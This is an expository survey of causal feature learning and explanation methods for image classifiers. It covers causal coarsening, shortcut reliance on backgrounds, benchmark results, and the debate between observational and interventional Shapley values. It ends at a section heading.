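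The spurious correlate S is the variable that distinguishes the observational classes within each causal class. Pictures without a horizontal bar have an observed probability of 0.1 or 0.6, and those with one have 0.4 or 0.9. In both cases, the presence of a vertical bar accounts for the difference, so S is the presence of a vertical bar. (Strictly, S is a number, and Chalupka and colleagues allow any numbering within each causal class. S matches the vertical bar only if the numbering is consistent across the two classes.)

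Chalupka and colleagues prove that C and S together contain everything in the picture that helps to predict T, so P(T | I) = P(T | C, S). They also prove that no variable with lower entropy, a measure of information, predicts T equally well. A grid of 10 by 10 pixels allows 2¹⁰⁰ different pictures, but two yes-or-no facts predict the response to any of them as well as the full picture could.

Once we know the causal class of a replacement picture, we know how probable the picture makes the response, and knowing its pixel values as well tells us nothing more about that probability. This counts against some critics' objection to Woodward's account that a more detailed explanation always answers more what-if questions. If they were right, a full list of pixel values would be a better explanation than any statement about bars.

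However, C and S don't always separate cause from correlation completely. Suppose there are only two pictures, one all white and one all black. A hidden fair coin determines how likely the picture is to be white: 90% on heads and 10% on tails. The probability of a response is 0.2, plus 0.2 if the picture is white, plus 0.4 if the coin landed heads.

| Picture | Observed probability | Probability after manipulation |
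| --- | --- | --- |
| White | 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.76 | 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.60 |
| Black | 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.24 | 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.40 |

The two pictures are in different observational classes and in different causal classes, so there is nothing left for S to distinguish. Colour is a cause, but its effect is 0.20, while the observed difference is 0.52. A feature can therefore be a cause even when most of its correlation with the outcome comes from a confounder. Chalupka and colleagues describe this kind of case in an appendix, without numbers.

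### Changing a feature without changing the others

Chalupka and colleagues argue that pixels make up a feature rather than cause it, because it must be possible, at least to some extent, to manipulate a cause and its effect separately. We can't add a horizontal bar to an image without changing its pixels.

Nobody can intervene on a feature directly. To carry out do(C = c′), one needs a replacement picture in which C has the value c′ and S keeps its value. This can be difficult when two features share pixels. In a picture with both a horizontal and a vertical bar, the bars cross at one pixel. Whitening the whole row removes the horizontal bar but also leaves a gap in the vertical one, which then no longer counts as a bar. A correct intervention whitens part of the row and leaves the crossing black.

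Sometimes there is no suitable replacement. For example, nobody can make a picture brighter while keeping it completely black. Chalupka and colleagues don't regard this as a special problem for pictures, since a screen can show any arrangement of pixels, while physical constraints limit interventions on ordinary objects far more.

Having too many possible replacements for a feature is also a problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions statisticians who find a causal claim unclear when "manipulating the cause" could mean several things with different results. "The grass caused the prediction" is unclear in this way, because replacing the grass with sand might leave the prediction at "cow", while replacing it with water might change it. A clear causal claim about the background has to name both the background in the photograph and the one that replaces it.

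### The Causal Coarsening Theorem

In the bar example, each causal class consists of two whole observational classes. The pictures with observed probabilities of 0.1 and 0.6 make up one causal class, and those with 0.4 and 0.9 make up the other. The causal grouping is called a coarsening of the observational one because it merges groups but never splits them. By the Causal Coarsening Theorem, this is true of almost all models of this kind. "Almost all" means that the exceptions have zero volume in the space of possible probabilities, just as a line has zero area in a square.

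The theorem reduces the number of experiments needed, because if no observational class contains pictures with different effects, testing one picture from each class is enough. Chalupka and colleagues therefore group unaltered pictures into classes by observed probability, measure the response to one manipulated picture per class, assign that result to every other picture in the class, and train a network on these new values. The bars example would need four experiments, however many pictures it contained.

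Some experiments are still necessary. Suppose that the vertical bar and the coin H2 affect the response, instead of the horizontal bar and H1:

P(T = 1) = 0.1 + 0.3 × H2 + 0.5 × v,

where v is 1 if the picture contains a vertical bar. The observed probabilities are 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 for the same four kinds of picture as before. But now painting in a vertical bar raises the probability from 0.25 to 0.75, and painting in a horizontal bar does nothing. No number of unaltered pictures could tell the two models apart. *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents* (2020) summarises the theorem as a proof that the causal grouping "can be learned from observational rather than experimental data", which is too strong. The theorem only tells us which mergers to consider.

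Exceptions are easy to construct. Suppose both coefficients in the original model are 0.4, so that P(T = 1) = 0.1 + 0.4 × H1 + 0.4 × h.

| Bars in the picture | Observed probability | Probability after manipulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Horizontal only | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Vertical only | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Pictures with only a horizontal bar and pictures with only a vertical bar are now in the same observational class, although painting them has different effects. Someone who tested one picture from this class would get the wrong answer for half the class. Chalupka and colleagues describe the two bars in their example as equally strong correlates of the response. With fair coins, exactly equal correlations would always produce this exception, so the theorem can cover their example only if the correlations differ slightly.

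The proof shows why such cases are rare. Two pictures with different effects can have the same observed probability only if the probabilities in the model satisfy a particular polynomial equation. Unless such an equation holds for every choice of probabilities, its solutions have zero volume. In the bar example, with positive coefficients, the equation holds only when the two coefficients are equal.

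The theorem's original wording has a flaw, though. It takes the observational classes as given and states that almost all models with those classes obey the rule. But the three observational classes in the last table force the two coefficients to be equal, and every positive value they could share breaks the rule. Taking those classes as given therefore already assumes the coincidence that the proof treats as rare. *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (2025) presents a 2017 version that instead takes as given the causal classes and a grouping that describes the confounding. This version avoids the problem because pictures with different effects would then share an observational class only by coincidence.

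Near-exceptions matter more in practice because they don't have zero volume. With coefficients of 0.41 and 0.40, the two middle probabilities would be 0.51 and 0.50. A researcher would need about 19,000 pictures of each kind before a gap of 0.01 exceeded the usual 95% margin of error. With less data, they might well put the two kinds in one class and run one experiment where two were needed.

*Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) proves a version of the theorem that groups effects as well as causes, for outcomes more complicated than yes or no. *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* extends it to continuous quantities by dividing them into intervals.

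### Learning to change the cause

Chalupka and colleagues also wanted a program to make the changes. Their manipulator takes a picture and a target causal class, and searches for the most similar picture in that class. In practice, it uses a trained network to estimate each candidate's causal class, and minimises a weighted sum of the estimate's distance from the target and the candidate's distance from the original picture. This favours small edits, but it doesn't check that the spurious correlate stays the same.

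The researchers first tested the method on bar pictures, in an experiment called GRATING. Each picture had at most one bar of each kind, and random noise filled about 3% of the pixels. They used the theorem to assign causal values to unaltered pictures and trained a small network, with one hidden layer of 100 units, on those values. In each round, the manipulator edited a batch of pictures, and the researchers checked the edits against the true model, added the checked pictures to the training set, and retrained the network.

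Almost 40% of the edits failed to change the cause in the first round, compared with about 6% after twenty rounds. By then the manipulator added or removed horizontal bars, left the vertical ones unchanged, and changed fewer irrelevant pixels.

The early failures show that training on correct causal values for unaltered pictures was not enough to make the network reliable on edited ones. An edit could change the network's guess without adding or removing a complete bar. Chalupka and colleagues compare these edited pictures to adversarial examples, which are pictures with small changes that fool a classifier. The later success is good evidence that the method can find a cause when experiments are available, but here the researchers had built the cause into a simulation and could check every edit perfectly.

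The second experiment used handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and human judges. For the digit 7, the outcome was whether a person would say the picture contained a 7, and the manipulator had to turn other digits into 7s, and 7s into something else, with as little change as possible. The researchers trained ten manipulators, one per digit, each on 2,500 pictures of its own digit and 2,500 of others. In every round, each manipulator edited 1,000 pictures, and 200 people judged the results. Five people looked at each of the 10,000 edited pictures and typed the digit they saw, or a question mark if they couldn't recognise one. The majority answer determined whether the edit had worked.

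The error fell over the rounds here too, but the edits grew larger, whereas in GRATING they stayed about the same size. The manipulator had to remove and add whole strokes to convince people that a 9 had become a 0. The smallest change that was enough for the first network was therefore too small for human observers.

The experiment on digits did not test whether the method can tell a cause from a spurious correlate. People had labelled the digits by looking at the images, so Chalupka and colleagues treat the dataset as causal, with no confounder to remove. Only GRATING included a spurious correlate, and the researchers knew in advance which feature it was.

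## Causing the prediction and causing the label

Researchers who write about the "causal features" of an image may mean features that cause the network's prediction or features that cause the correct label. A feature is a prediction-cause if intervening on it changes the network's output, and a label-cause if intervening on it changes which class is correct. Chalupka and colleagues' definition covers both, since its observer can be a network or a person.

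### A network trained on the bar pictures

Suppose a network has learned P(T = 1 | image) perfectly from the unaltered pictures in the bar example, where the horizontal bar causes the response T and the vertical bar is only correlated with T. The network outputs 0.1 for no bars, 0.4 for a horizontal bar only, 0.6 for a vertical bar only and 0.9 for both. Suppose someone then paints a bar into one of the pictures.

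| Bar painted in | Change in the network's output | Change in the probability of T |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vertical | +0.5 | 0 |
| Horizontal | +0.3 | +0.3 |

The network's output depends only on the picture, so painting in a vertical bar raises that output from 0.1 to 0.6, or from 0.4 to 0.9. The vertical bar is therefore a cause of the network's output, even though its correlation with T is spurious.

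The contrast is even sharper for the predicted class. If the network predicts a response whenever its output is above 0.5, it does so exactly when the picture contains a vertical bar, and the horizontal bar never changes the prediction.

Training favours this network because it classifies 75% of unaltered pictures correctly, while a network that used only the horizontal bar would classify 65% correctly. But if someone paints the bars at random, without regard to the hidden coins that normally place them, the accuracy of the network that uses both bars drops to 50%, which is no better than guessing, while that of the horizontal-bar network stays at 65%.

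### Four combinations

A feature can be a cause of the prediction, of the label, of both or of neither. The examples below are made up.

| Changes the prediction? | Changes the label? | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | The body of a cow. Replacing it with a horse's body changes both to "horse". |
| Yes | No | The grass behind a cow. Replacing it with sand changes the prediction to "camel", but the animal is still a cow. |
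| No | Yes | A short stroke at the top of a handwritten 1. Adding it makes people read a 7, but the network still predicts 1. |
| No | No | A date stamp in the corner of a photograph of a cow. Removing it changes nothing. |

The grass is a shortcut, a feature that the network relies on although it does not make the label correct. Coloured patches in photographs of skin may be another. The date stamp causes neither the prediction nor the label, but it can still correlate with the class, for example if one photographer took most of the cow pictures. A method that looks for features with a high P(T | P) could then select the date stamp.

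Whether a feature causes the label also depends on where the label comes from. When people label photographs by looking at them, editing a photograph to turn a cow into a horse changes the label. When the label for a chest scan comes from a laboratory test, editing the scan does not change the label, so a lesion in the scan is an effect of the disease and not a cause of the label. Researchers often call such features "causal" anyway.

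### "Causal" as a word about the label

In *Generative Interventions for Causal Learning*, Mao, Cha and colleagues (2020) use "causal" to mean causing the label. Photographs of ladles often show a hand, but the hand doesn't make the object a ladle. In their causal graph, an unobserved confounder produces both the label and the "nuisances", such as hands, backgrounds and camera angles. They say that a classifier is not causal if it predicts the label from nuisances better than chance. Yet if removing the hand lowers such a classifier's ladle score, the hand is a cause of that score.

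To weaken these correlations, they used an image-generating network to vary the viewpoint and background in the same way for every class, and added the resulting images to the training data. A ResNet-152 trained this way reached 39.3% top-1 accuracy on ObjectNet, a test set that shows objects in unusual positions and settings, which was over 9 points above the published benchmark. The experiment shows that training can change what a network relies on. The researchers assumed from the start, rather than showed, that hands and backgrounds are not label-causes.

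*Discovering Causal Signals in Images* (2016) uses the word in a third sense, for causal relationships within the scene, such as one object being present because another is. It contrasts these with the subject of experiments on the labelling process, which look for pixel changes that lead to a different label.

### CausalCAM and the "wrong" region

Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2021), in *Extracting Causal Visual Features for Limited Label Classification*, cite that paper for a division between causal features, which lie within the object's body, and context features, which surround it. They then drop the division by location. For them, a causal feature is one whose presence makes the decision P more likely and whose absence makes it less likely. This makes it a claim about the prediction. Their method, later named CausalCAM, doesn't intervene to find such features, because interventions on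 medical scans can be "long, complex, unethical or impossible". It computes a causal map from other heat maps in three steps:

1. Compute the Grad-CAM map for P, which the method treats as a mixture of causal and context features.
2. Estimate the context from contrastive maps. Take the map for "Why P or Q?", then subtract the maps for "Why neither P nor Q?" and "Why not P with 100% confidence?"
3. Subtract this estimate from the Grad-CAM map.

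The weak point is the second step, which treats whatever distinguishes P from Q as context. A spoonbill's neck distinguishes it from a flamingo, but the neck is part of the bird, and changing it might well change the prediction. (The final formula, as printed, also reverses the sign of the Grad-CAM term. That reversal turns Grad-CAM into the "What if not P?" map, so the formula may contain a misprint.) The method is also practical only for a few classes, since the number of maps doubles with each added class, from 4 for two classes to 1,024 for ten.

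Prabhushankar and AlRegib tested the method on 349 chest CT scans from patients with COVID-19 and 463 from patients without it. They blacked out everything outside the marked region and measured how often a network still classified the scan correctly. They took regions from a ResNet-18 and compared CausalCAM with Grad-CAM on four other networks at five thresholds. CausalCAM gave the higher accuracy in 19 of the 20 comparisons, while keeping less of each scan. They report that it also gave the higher accuracy in 10 of 20 comparisons with regions from a ResNet-34, but the accuracies they list are higher for CausalCAM in 7, equal in 2 and lower in 11. CausalCAM kept less of the scan there too, so its lower accuracy in those 11 doesn't prove that its regions were worse chosen.

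One scan from a patient with COVID-19 had a circle around the visible sign of the disease, but CausalCAM marked a different region, at the bottom right. Given only that region, ResNet-18 classified the scan correctly and with more confidence than when given only the Grad-CAM region. The lecture *Causality and Visual Explainability* (Prabhushankar and AlRegib, 2023) presents this result under the heading "Visual Causal Features increase the confidence in the wrong regions!"

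The heading sounds like a paradox because it uses both senses of "cause". The features are "causal" because they raise the network's confidence, and the regions are "wrong" because they lie away from the sign of disease. These descriptions would contradict each other if "causal" meant lying on the object, but here they are evidence of a possible shortcut. Blacking out the rest of the scan is an intervention, and it showed that the remaining region was enough for the network to make a confident prediction. However, the network had not trained on scans that were mostly black, so the region may matter less in a complete scan. Calling the region wrong also assumes that nothing outside the circle is relevant to the diagnosis.

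### Causal interventional training

The same lecture describes causal interventional training, a method that Qin, Zhang and colleagues published in 2021. It treats an image as a small causal model with separate variables for the object's features (X), the context (C) and the label (Y). Two further variables link X and C. A is context that fits common sense, perhaps water around a boat, and B is noisy context. The method uses saliency maps, which are heat maps of the parts of an image that stand out or count most, to determine which parts belong to X, A and B.

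Prabhushankar and AlRegib note that the method needs a well-centred object and that its outcome depends on the saliency method and network used. The method can also be circular. If the map comes from a network that relies on grass, it may mark the grass, and the training would then treat grass as part of the cow. The method therefore assumes that the maps already pick out the object. Better accuracy after such training would show that the division helped the network, but not that X contains the label-causes.

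### What happens when the background changes

Researchers can test for shortcuts more directly by cutting out an object and placing it on a new background. The object determines the label, so the label stays the same. If the prediction changes, something other than the object caused the change, either the new background or a flaw in the editing.

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, designed a test that separates what causes the prediction from what causes the label. They grouped ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, bird and vehicle, and used 450 test pictures of each. In one set, Mixed-Same, they pasted each object onto a background from another picture of its own class. In the other, Mixed-Rand, the background came from a random class. Both sets contain cut-and-paste flaws, so the difference in accuracy between them measures the effect of the background's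 class.

*LeVLJEPA* (2026) reports the same test on three current image encoders, which are networks that learned from pictures paired with captions. The researchers gave each encoder a simple classifier trained on the nine classes.

| Network | Original pictures | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Difference between mixed sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet (2020) | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 |
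| ResNet-50 trained on the nine classes (2020) | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 |
| InfoNCE encoder (2026) | 95.98% | 89.41% | 77.31% | 12.10 |
| SigLIP encoder (2026) | 96.44% | 89.41% | 78.35% | 11.06 |
| LeVLJEPA encoder (2026) | 96.96% | 91.01% | 79.75% | 11.26 |

Cutting and pasting lowered the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50's accuracy by 13.9 points, and changing the background class lowered it by only another 6.0. Measured against the original pictures, the background's effect would have appeared to be almost 20 points. *LeVLJEPA* uses that kind of comparison to present its own encoder as the least sensitive to background, but SigLIP is slightly less sensitive when measured by the difference between the mixed sets. The newer encoders still lose 11 to 12 points when the background's class changes, so training on captions hasn't removed the effect.

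Xiao and colleagues also searched for the worst background for each object, and for 87.5% of objects they found one that made the network predict the background's class. They estimate that about 35% of pictures "require" their background, meaning the network classified the original correctly but failed on the Mixed-Rand version. That figure is probably too high, because it includes failures caused by a misleading new background or a poor cut-out.

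Newer tests use all or most of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. *ImageNet-BG* (Piekarek and Szyc, 2025) tested 13 networks on objects placed on real scenes and on plain or abstract backgrounds. On real scenes, ResNet-152's accuracy fell from 80.6% to 66.4%, and that of ConvNeXt-L, the most robust network, fell from 84.8% to 75.3%. Human annotators also rated how well each class survives being cut out. On the classes with the top rating, ConvNeXt-L lost only 4.9 points, compared with 9.5 overall, which suggests that poor cut-outs account for part of the larger drop.

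The averages combine classes with very different results. Piekarek and Szyc found that mean accuracy across the networks fell from 95.6% to 15.4% for rugby balls and from 96.4% to 21.9% for basketballs, though neither class had a high rating. Accuracy rose for some classes with the top rating, from 54.2% to 74.3% for typewriter keyboards and from 26.7% to 40.8% for garden spiders. The original surroundings of the keyboards and spiders may have contained something that pointed to another class.

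In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) measured the effect at different distances between classes. They removed the original object from each of 1,137 scenes and inserted other objects, ranked by how far their class was from the original one. They calculated distance from the weights that ten classifiers had learned for each class, counting two classes as close if their weight vectors pointed in similar directions. In all 35 networks they tested, accuracy declined as the distance grew, by 9 to 19 points between the closest and the most distant classes. All these pictures were composites, so pasting alone can't explain the decline. The trend also held after they controlled for the object's size and position. However, distances based on a dictionary of word meanings gave curves of a different shape.

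Bersch and colleagues also tested six networks on the scenes with no object in them. The networks still predicted the missing object's class 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. Most scenes, especially natural ones, made distant objects harder to recognise, but a minority, more often scenes of human surroundings, made them easier.

The background can even affect the prediction more than the person's action does. *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (2025) tested CLIP, a widely used network that matches pictures to text, on video frames that show a person performing one action against the background of another. Choosing among 400 actions, CLIP named the person's action in 4.3% of cases and the background's in 15.1%. When the background was a weather-forecast studio, it predicted "presenting weather forecast" 89.1% of the time.

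*Concept Regions Matter* (2025), which tested many versions of CLIP, points out that a drop in accuracy doesn't by itself prove that a network relied on the background. An edited picture may be harder to recognise. Errors in which the network predicts the background's class, such as the weather forecast, are better evidence.

### Whether reliance on context is a fault

The strongest evidence that context is harmful comes from Waterbirds, a dataset of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto water and land backgrounds. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (Setpal and Liu, 2026) trained a ResNet-50 on a version in which every bird matches its background. The model reached 98.7% accuracy on matching test pictures but only 41.7% on mismatched ones, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

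They call such contextual cues "non-causal", although the cues do cause the prediction and only fail to cause the label. They change the loss to penalise contributions from outside the object, using masks that show where the object is. Accuracy on mismatched birds rose to 73.3%, while accuracy on matching birds fell to 94.4%. On ImageNet, the same change raised accuracy on new backgrounds from 74.8% to 75.8% and lowered ordinary accuracy from 82.9% to 81.9%. The bar example has the same trade-off, because ignoring a spurious correlate lowers accuracy for as long as the correlation lasts.

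This result depends on the masks. When every waterbird in training is on water, the pictures and labels alone can't show whether "waterbird" refers to the bird or to the water, and Setpal and Liu's masks supply that information. The problem can remain even without such one-sided training. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) tested CLIP and its newer relative SigLIP 2 on Waterbirds without training them on it. Average accuracy was 74.5% and 72.4%, respectively, but only about 51% for each in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. They also found that each network's numerical representation of a scene is close to the sum of its representations of the object alone and the background alone, so the background remains a strong part of the representation.

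Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, object to dismissing all such correlations as "spurious". In one of their examples, CLIP classified a tight crop of a car as a plug but got the full picture right. In another, it classified a crop of an apple correctly but labelled the full picture a tennis ball. In their tests of SigLIP 2 on whole datasets, cropping lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 82.1% to 77.2%, but raised it from 60.9% to 64.6% on ImageNet-A, a set of pictures chosen because classifiers tend to get them wrong. Some of the loss on ImageNet may come from crops that missed the object.

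Fungi provide the strongest argument for using context, because many species grow only in certain surroundings. When Janouskova and colleagues cropped the pictures to the fungus, the score of a network specialised in biology fell from 18.6% to 13.6%. The label here is the species, which wouldn't change if someone repainted the cap or the forest in the photograph. Both are evidence of the species, and the forest is good evidence wherever the network will be used on fungi in their usual habitats. The background in Waterbirds is bad evidence on the mismatched test pictures because the correlation between background and bird no longer holds there. Reliance on context is a fault when the network will be used where the correlation fails, or when its task is to recognise the object whatever surrounds it. Whether or not the reliance is a fault, an answer to "why this species?" has to mention the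 forest if changing the forest would change the prediction.

A network can become more robust without giving up all context. Janouskova and colleagues classified both the crop and the full picture, weighted each answer by how clearly the picture contained a distinct object, and kept the more confident one. With SigLIP 2, this method reached 82.4% accuracy on ImageNet, slightly above the full picture alone, and raised accuracy on ObjectNet from 60.7% to 64.0%.

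## Why the two answers can differ when the network is a fixed function of the pixels

There is an objection to applying the distinction between correlation and causation to a trained network at all. In the bar example, seeing a picture and painting it gave different probabilities because a hidden coin also affected the response. A network computes its scores from the pixels and nothing else. If i is a complete picture, then

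P(prediction | image = i) = P(prediction | do(image = i)),

and both sides are 0 or 1. For whole pictures, correlation and causation coincide.

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, accept that for most local methods the pixels of a given picture determine the output, so there is no probability and no confounding. Karimi (2026), in *Position*, likewise treats a deterministic network as a causal model in its own right. The layers and outputs are the model's variables, and the input picture is its fixed background conditions.

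The network computes the bicycle score from every pixel, but an answer to "why bicycle?" names only one or two features. "The picture contains a car" is true of millions of pictures with different bicycle scores. To relate the car to the score, we have to average over the rest of the picture. The average score among pictures that contain a car can differ from the average after we add a car to pictures.

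### A network that ignores the car

Goyal and colleagues imagine training pictures in which cars and bicycles have a correlation of 0.8, and a network that recognises bicycles without relying on cars. Editing out the cars barely changes the network's bicycle score.

For example, let x₁ be 1 if a picture contains a bicycle and 0 if it doesn't, and let x₂ be the same for a car. The network's bicycle score is f = x₁. Each object appears in half of the pictures, and x₁ and x₂ are equal in 90% of all pictures.

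| | Car | No car |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bicycle | 45% | 5% |
| No bicycle | 5% | 45% |

The correlation is (0.45 − 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.25 = 0.8. Among pictures with a car, the average score is

E[f | x₂ = 1] = 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9,

and among pictures without one it is 0.1. Now suppose someone paints a car into every picture that lacks one. Half of the pictures still contain a bicycle, so

E[f | do(x₂ = 1)] = 0.5.

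Painting out every car also gives 0.5. The observed difference is 0.8 but the causal effect is zero, even though nothing random happens inside the network. The correlation comes from how the pictures arise, perhaps because street scenes tend to contain both objects and forest scenes tend to contain neither. If the two features were independent, seeing a car would also give 0.5.

For one photograph with both objects, every pixel is known and the score is 1. But many local methods reintroduce an average by hiding part of the photograph and filling the gap. Goyal and colleagues say that confounding might affect the methods that change pixels using a model learned from data. Suppose such a method hides the bicycle and leaves the car. A model trained on the pictures above would put a bicycle back 90% of the time, so the average score would be 0.9. If the method ignored the car when filling the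 gap, the average would be 0.5.

### Shapley values, computed both ways

Shapley values depend on this choice throughout, because calculating them requires leaving out every combination of features. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its members. When they are used to explain a prediction, the features are the members, and the winnings are the difference between this picture's score and the average score.

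Let v(S) be the expected score when only the features in the set S are known. Start with no features known and reveal them one at a time. The contribution of feature i is the change in v when i is revealed, and its Shapley value φᵢ is the average contribution over all possible orders. With n features,

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where S runs over all sets that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S.

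The formula doesn't specify what "known" means. The observational version, v(S) = E[f | X_S = x_S], averages over pictures that happen to have the known features. The interventional version, v(S) = E[f | do(X_S = x_S)], sets those features and draws the others from their distribution across all pictures. Many papers call the two versions "conditional" and "marginal".

For a picture with both a bicycle and a car, the values are as follows.

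| Features known | v by observation | v by intervention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bicycle | 1 | 1 |
| Car | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

There are only two orders, bicycle first or car first. By observation,

φ(bicycle) = ½ [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.9)] = 0.3,

φ(car) = ½ [(0.9 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.2.

By intervention,

φ(bicycle) = ½ [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.5)] = 0.5,

φ(car) = ½ [(0.5 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.

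Both pairs add up to 0.5, the amount by which this picture's score exceeds the average. The observational version gives two-fifths of that to a feature the network ignores. For a picture with a bicycle and no car, it gives the bicycle 0.7 and the missing car −0.2, as if the car's absence had lowered the score. The interventional values are still 0.5 and 0.

### The case for intervening

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum use the same function, f = x₁, with two features that always agree. The observational version gives each feature 0.25 when both are present, so you can't tell from the values which one the function uses. They conclude that this version is the wrong way to drop a feature.

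Janzing and colleagues criticize the theory behind SHAP, a popular software package for Shapley values. Its creators, Lundberg and Lee, defined the values by observation in 2017 but approximated them with the interventional formula, which is much easier to compute. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation was already correct and that these changes made SHAP worse.

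Janzing and colleagues argue that to intervene on a classifier's inputs, we only need to know that the inputs cause the output, which is certain. We don't need to know how cars, bicycles and streets affect one another, because the features of the real object are separate from the inputs to the algorithm. The two normally have equal values, but a programmer can overwrite an input without changing the object. This is the same distinction as the one between causing the prediction and causing the label.

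Their experiments add less than the argument does. They used linear functions and defined a feature's correct contribution as its weight times the difference between its value and its mean. Interventional values came closer to this standard than observational ones, both on simulated data and on smartphone measurements of human activity. But for a linear function the exact interventional value equals that standard, so apart from sampling error, this result was almost guaranteed.

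### True to the model or true to the data

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) hold that neither version is right in general. They illustrate the disagreement with health records of 25,535 people and a linear model that predicts death within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Interventional values gave body mass index no credit, while observational values gave it some because it correlates with the features in the model. Chen and colleagues suggest that observational values could therefore help reveal a model that relies on stand-ins for a sensitive feature its makers left out.

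They then tried both versions on two tasks. In the first, a model predicted whether applicants would default on a loan. For each applicant, the researchers ranked the features by Shapley value and set up to ten of them, one after another, to the average applicant's value. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. (This was again nearly guaranteed, since in their model such a change alters the log odds of default by exactly the interventional value.)

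The second task used the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with leukaemia. The researchers simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise, and fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one of several correlated features and drop the others. Here the observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes. The lasso had dropped some of them, but observational values still assigned them importance because they were correlated with genes it kept.

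Observational values spread credit over correlated genes whether or not those genes affect the response, so the gene result doesn't show that they find causes. Spreading credit helps when a model has missed genes that affect the response and hurts when it has correctly ignored one that doesn't. Chen and colleagues also spread credit with interventional values by switching to a model that spreads its weights across correlated genes. They recommend being true to the model for most explanations, since the usual aim is to explain the model itself, as in "Why did the network call this a bicycle?"

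### Pictures that never occur

The main objection to the interventional version is that it tests the network on impossible inputs. Assuming that bicycles and cars always appear together, we can compare three networks on a picture with both.

| Bicycle score | Observational values (bicycle, car) | Interventional values (bicycle, car) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5, 0 |
| x₂ | 0.25, 0.25 | 0, 0.5 |
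| x₁ × x₂ | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |

All three networks give the same scores to every picture that occurs. Observational values depend only on those scores, so they are the same in every row. Interventional values differ between the networks, but only because they use scores for pictures with one object and not the other. Training did not constrain how the networks score such pictures.

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, warn that two networks can agree on all realistic inputs and still have very different interventional values. They cite Slack and colleagues (2020), whose models relied entirely on a sensitive feature, such as racial background, for realistic inputs. Slack and colleagues made that feature's Shapley values vanish by changing the models' behaviour only on unrealistic inputs.

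The objection shows that an interventional answer can mislead about ordinary pictures. But the observational answer still can't explain what the network uses, because it is the same for the first two rows of the table. The difference between those rows matters when someone shows the network a bicycle on an empty road.

### Two attempts at a compromise

Taufiq and colleagues propose intervening but counting only realistic results. Their method, ManifoldShap, defines

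v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X ∈ Z],

where Z is a set of inputs that the researcher accepts as realistic. The answer then depends on where Z ends. Take the original pictures, in which the objects agree 90% of the time, and the network that ignores cars. If Z includes all four combinations, ManifoldShap gives the interventional values, 0.5 and 0. If Z leaves out the two rare combinations, setting x₂ to 1 forces x₁ to be 1 too, so v(car) = 1 and the car gets 0.25. That is more than the 0.2 it got by observation. The method protects against manipulation outside Z, but when two features nearly always agree it may bring back the credit for the unused one.

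*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) instead uses real-world causal links between features. One of its examples is a model that predicts bicycle rentals from temperature alone, although season affects temperature. The paper compares two days at 13 °C, one in autumn and one in winter. Interventional values in Janzing and colleagues' sense are the same for both predictions, even though 13 °C is warm for winter and cool for autumn.

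Suppose the model adds 10 rentals per degree, and the average temperature is 12 °C over the year, 4 °C in winter and 14 °C in autumn. For a 13 °C day in either season, the model predicts 10 rentals above average. Janzing and colleagues' version assigns all 10 to temperature on both days. Causal Shapley values split the indirect effect of season evenly between the two features, so season gets −40 and temperature +50 on the winter day, while season gets +10 and temperature 0 on the autumn day.

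This is a sensible answer to how season affects predicted rentals through the weather, but it doesn't mean that the model uses season as an input. If the street scene is the common cause of the car and the bicycle, their values are again 0.5 and 0, because adding a car to a street doesn't make a bicycle appear.

### No settled default

Researchers still disagree about which version is standard. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the observational version as standard and leaves the other aside. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of widely used software default to the interventional version. It accepts that this version has a principled causal interpretation but builds on the observational one, partly because the interventional version can evaluate the model on unrealistic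 inputs.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that one version concerns forcing a feature to change and the other concerns observing it, and that the two agree only when features are independent. They want every paper to state which version it uses. The names also vary between papers. Sarpong and Commey describe a method by Frye and colleagues as interventional, while Chen and colleagues list Frye's work as observational.

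Karimi blames most disputes about explanation on a failure to state the causal model. Naming the model settles the example of the car. The car has no effect on the score if the model is the network, but it is evidence of a bicycle if the model is the process that produces street photographs. Karimi's theorem that the true causal model suffices for explanation is less informative, because Karimi defines a correct answer as whatever that model predicts.

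### Suppressors: features that matter without correlating

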